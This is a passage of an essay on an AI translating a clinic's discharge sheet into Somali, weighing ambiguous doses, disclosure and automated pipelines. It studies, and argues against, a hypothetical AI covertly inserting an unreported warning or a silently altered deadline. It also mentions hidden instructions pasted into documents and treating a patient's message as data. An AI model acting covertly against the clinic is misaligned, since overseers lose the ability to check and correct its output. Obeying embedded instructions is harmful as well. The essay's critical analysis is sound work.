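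For most doubts it would be absurd. If the AI also asks whether "clinic" should become the Somali for "health centre", staff will soon stop reading its questions, including the one about apixaban. OpenAI's rule of thumb in 2025 was that a model should mention uncertainty when it would or should change what the user does, and more firmly when a mistake could hurt someone. (This helps only if the model's doubts track its real errors.)

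The AI doesn't have to choose between a finished sheet and none. It can translate everything except the dose and leave a gap that even someone who reads no Somali will notice, marked in English capitals. Its message to the clinic might read:

"The apixaban line could mean 2.5 mg twice a day or 5 mg twice a day. Which did the doctor prescribe? I have left the dose blank until you answer. I was also unsure of the usual Somali phrase for 'tarry stools', so I wrote 'black, sticky stools'. If an interpreter is available, could you ask the patient what she would look for?"

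The clinic can act on every part of this message without reading Somali. It can also check the answer afterwards, because "2.5 mg" looks the same in both languages.

The positions lead to different actions if the manager replies, "Just put the normal dose, we're busy." If the clinic's word is final, the AI might warn her once more and write 5 mg. A patient-first AI would refuse. Nord would probably have the translator point out that the question is what the doctor meant, and the manager is not the doctor. That seems the best reply, because it respects the clinic's authority and sends the question to the person there who can answer it. Until the doctor answers, the AI can deliver the rest of the sheet and leave the dose blank. Even someone who thinks the clinic should decide can accept this, because nobody with authority over the dose has decided it yet.

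### A note the clinic cannot read

Suppose instead that nobody answers, and the AI writes 5 mg and adds a sentence in Somali: "The dose on this sheet may be wrong. Ask a pharmacist before you take the first tablet." The AI does not tell the clinic about the sentence. The page looks about as the manager expected, perhaps a line longer, so she prints it.

The advice is sensible and might save the patient from a serious bleed. The AI has no selfish motive. Someone who considered only this patient and this afternoon could reasonably approve.

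The note can still go wrong in ways that the AI will not see. The patient may read it after the pharmacy has closed and skip her tablets, which raises the risk of a clot. Or she may phone the clinic, where a nurse checks the English sheet, finds no such note and tells her to follow the instructions. The patient then has two contradictory messages, both apparently from the clinic, and the nurse cannot clear up the confusion because she does not know the note exists.

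The patient is misled too. The sheet has the clinic's name at the top, so she will believe her doctor wrote the warning. She can't tell that it came from software with no access to her chart.

Meanwhile the faulty English line stays in the clinic's files. Next week, another translator may put the same line into Arabic for a patient without noticing the ambiguity. If the AI had told the clinic, someone could have corrected the original for all later translations.

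The most general objection is to the habit of adding unreported notes, rather than to this particular note. The clinic cannot read the output, so its manager could not tell a helpful warning to patients from a mistaken one, or from an advertisement for another clinic. An AI might wrongly believe that a certain drug is too dangerous and, with the best of intentions, warn every Somali patient about it. Nobody who could correct the belief would learn of it. Someone could also hide an instruction to write to patients in a document that the clinic pastes in. A Somali speaker who finds an unreported sentence can treat it as a sign of a fault or tampering only if the AI never adds secret notes, even for good reasons.

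The clinic could check for such notes with a back-translation, which would normally reveal an extra sentence. This protects the clinic less if the same AI writes the back-translation, since an AI willing to hide the note could leave it out there too.

In 2025 OpenAI ruled out this conduct fairly directly. It said that, unless explicitly told to, a model must never covertly pursue a goal in a way that materially affects its content without telling whoever has the authority and getting their consent. The interpreters' standards also rule it out, because they require an interpreter who speaks for herself to tell both sides that she is doing so.

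Disclosure is useful only if it is specific. If the AI wrote "I made some small adaptations for Somali readers", the manager would not know that the sheet now questions the dose. The AI should show her where each addition is and give its exact meaning in English, and do the same for anything it has left out. She can then approve, change or remove each addition. If the note stays, it should carry a label in Somali so that the patient knows who wrote it.

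Not every extra word is an addition in this sense. "Black, sticky stools" is longer than "tarry stools" but conveys the same message, and translators routinely make such changes. The AI mentioned this one to the clinic only because it was unsure of the term. The sentence about the pharmacist is different because the doctor never wrote it and might disagree with it. A reasonable test is whether the doctor would recognise an exact English version of the translation as her own message.

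The AI loses little by asking if the clinic would welcome the note, and a clinic that would object may have a reason the AI has not thought of. For example, a pharmacist may be going through the tablets with the patient that afternoon.

### When the clinic wants the patient misled

Disclosure is a weak safeguard if the buyer wants to deceive the recipients. Suppose the manager writes: "Leave out the line about tarry stools. When patients read about bleeding they stop taking the drug, and our figures look bad." If the AI must report every addition to the clinic, the manager can delete every warning, and the rule helps the manager deceive patients who cannot read the original.

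The AI can refuse to produce the misleading sheet and explain why, but that may not help the patient. The manager can remove the line and paste the text into another tool, and the second AI will see nothing wrong. A sentence about bleeding that the first AI secretly included might be the only warning the patient gets. A covert note would therefore sometimes lead to a better outcome than an open refusal, and anyone who defends disclosure has to admit this.

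One reason to refuse openly anyway is that an AI will often misjudge who is deceiving whom. Suppose 10 in 10,000 requests aim to mislead a patient. The AI recognises 9 of these, but also wrongly suspects 1 percent of the 9,990 honest requests, or about 100. If it sends a covert note whenever it is suspicious, roughly 100 of its 109 notes go to patients of honest clinics. These figures are invented, but deliberate deception is surely rarer than requests that look odd to an AI that sees only one page. For example, a clinic might drop the line on bleeding because the patient already has a separate sheet about it.

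Open refusals would affect the same 100 honest clinics, but those clinics would notice and could correct the mistake, whereas nobody corrects a mistaken covert note. The manager can reply that the other sheet exists and attach it, and the AI can then finish the job.

This argument from error rates is weak when the evidence is overwhelming, as it nearly is in the manager's message about her figures. The remaining concern is the damage to all the other clinics, which could no longer rely on getting what they asked for. It is hard to say whether that outweighs one patient's safety, and people who put the patient first may reasonably say it doesn't. They would point out that most people would probably praise a human interpreter who whispered a warning to the patient.

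But the interpreter would be in the room, where the patient could ask her what she meant. The clinic could find out who had spoken, and a professional body could hear both sides. None of this is possible with a sentence in a printed sheet. The interpreters' code also lets her act only after less intrusive steps have failed, and an open refusal is a less intrusive step.

The better remedy is to give the AI somewhere else to report. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI did not want models to act as whistleblowers on their own initiative. It said it monitors for misuse automatically and may refer a case to the police after human review if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm. A regulator could offer something similar for patient information. Neither OpenAI nor a regulator would be likely to act before four o'clock, so the rule still leaves this patient worse off, and she had no say in it.

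The 2025 version of the Spec leaves a gap for milder deception, because an explicit instruction overrides the default against misleading third parties. In OpenAI's example, a company wants its chatbot to deflect questions about which model it runs on, and the model complies. Root rules against physical harm should stop a clinic from falsifying a dose, but they would do less to protect a patient whom the clinic wants to mislead about a price. For cases like that, OpenAI relies largely on its usage policies for customers.

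### An advertisement and a bill

The balance depends on the text. If the clinic wants a Somali version of "Brighten your smile this summer!", the AI can depart freely from the English wording. A dull slogan loses the clinic some customers but hurts nobody else, so the clinic's taste should decide, and asking about every choice would waste its time. If the same advertisement promises a free check-up and the small print limits the offer to new patients, the translation must keep that limit, because a reader could otherwise end up with a bill.

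A buyer can also be openly hostile to the reader without deceiving her. The clinic's billing office might send a patient a letter demanding $900 within 14 days and threatening to call in debt collectors. The AI should translate the threat at full strength, because it is in the patient's interest to know exactly what the clinic is threatening. If the AI softened the letter out of kindness, she might put it aside and miss the deadline.

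The case changes if the billing office asks the AI to put seven days in the Somali version "so that they pay faster" and leave 14 in the English. Asking for the two texts to differ on a fact is much stronger evidence of deception than an omission, because an auditor who reads only the English file would find nothing wrong. The AI should refuse the change and offer an accurate translation. It should not agree and then write "fourteen" in Somali words, which the office would probably not notice. That would give the patient the right deadline, but it would also be another message sent without the buyer's knowledge.

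### No one to receive the flag

In many clinics, nobody would type a request. The record system would send each sheet to the AI and print whatever came back. If the AI began its answer with "I was unsure about the dose", that English sentence would appear at the top of a Somali patient's instructions. Software that kept only the translation would remove the warning.

OpenAI's 2025 examples include a similar problem in programming. A developer asks for a piece of code in another language and wants only the code back. The model is not supposed to ask a question. In the approved answer, it states its assumption in a code comment, where a programmer will see it. A discharge sheet has no place for such a note, because the patient reads all of it.

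The clinic and its software supplier should therefore decide beforehand what happens to a doubtful sheet. The system could let the AI return a "needs review" mark that stops the printer and alerts a nurse. For nights and weekends, the clinic could approve the wording of a fixed Somali note that tells the patient one line is unconfirmed and whom to call.

If nobody has arranged any of this, only worse options remain under each position. The AI can leave the apixaban line in English. A nurse at the printer may notice it, and a pharmacist can at least read it and phone the doctor. This also avoids quietly deciding anything for the doctor. If the AI guesses in fluent Somali, neither the nurse nor the pharmacist has a reason to check the line. If it refuses outright, the result might print as a blank page, which would be safe only if someone picks it up before the patient does.

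### The patient writes back

At nine that evening, the patient texts the number on her sheet and asks in Somali, "Is it one tablet or two?" What the AI may do now depends on how the message reaches it.

If the clinic has an AI answering that number, the patient is now a user. The clinic, as developer, still ranks above her, but her instructions now carry some weight, and the AI can speak to her directly because the clinic put it there for that purpose. It still does not know the dose, and should tell her so, explain how to reach the doctor on call or a pharmacist, and pass her question on to the clinic. If she adds that her stools have turned black, it should tell her to get medical help at once.

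The clinic may have told the AI not to discuss doses, which is reasonable, but the AI shouldn't change the subject or pretend that the sheet is clear. OpenAI's 2025 Spec says a model should not quietly apply a developer's instructions in a way that misleads the user. The AI can tell the patient that it can't answer this question and say who can.

The message might instead go to a nurse, who pastes it into the AI the next morning and asks for an English translation. The AI should then treat the patient's words as text to translate, not as instructions to follow. If her message includes "cancel my appointment on Friday", the AI should translate the sentence but leave the appointment in place, because the nurse has not asked it to cancel anything. It should also tell the nurse that the patient seems not to know how many tablets to take and may have been taking the wrong dose since last night.
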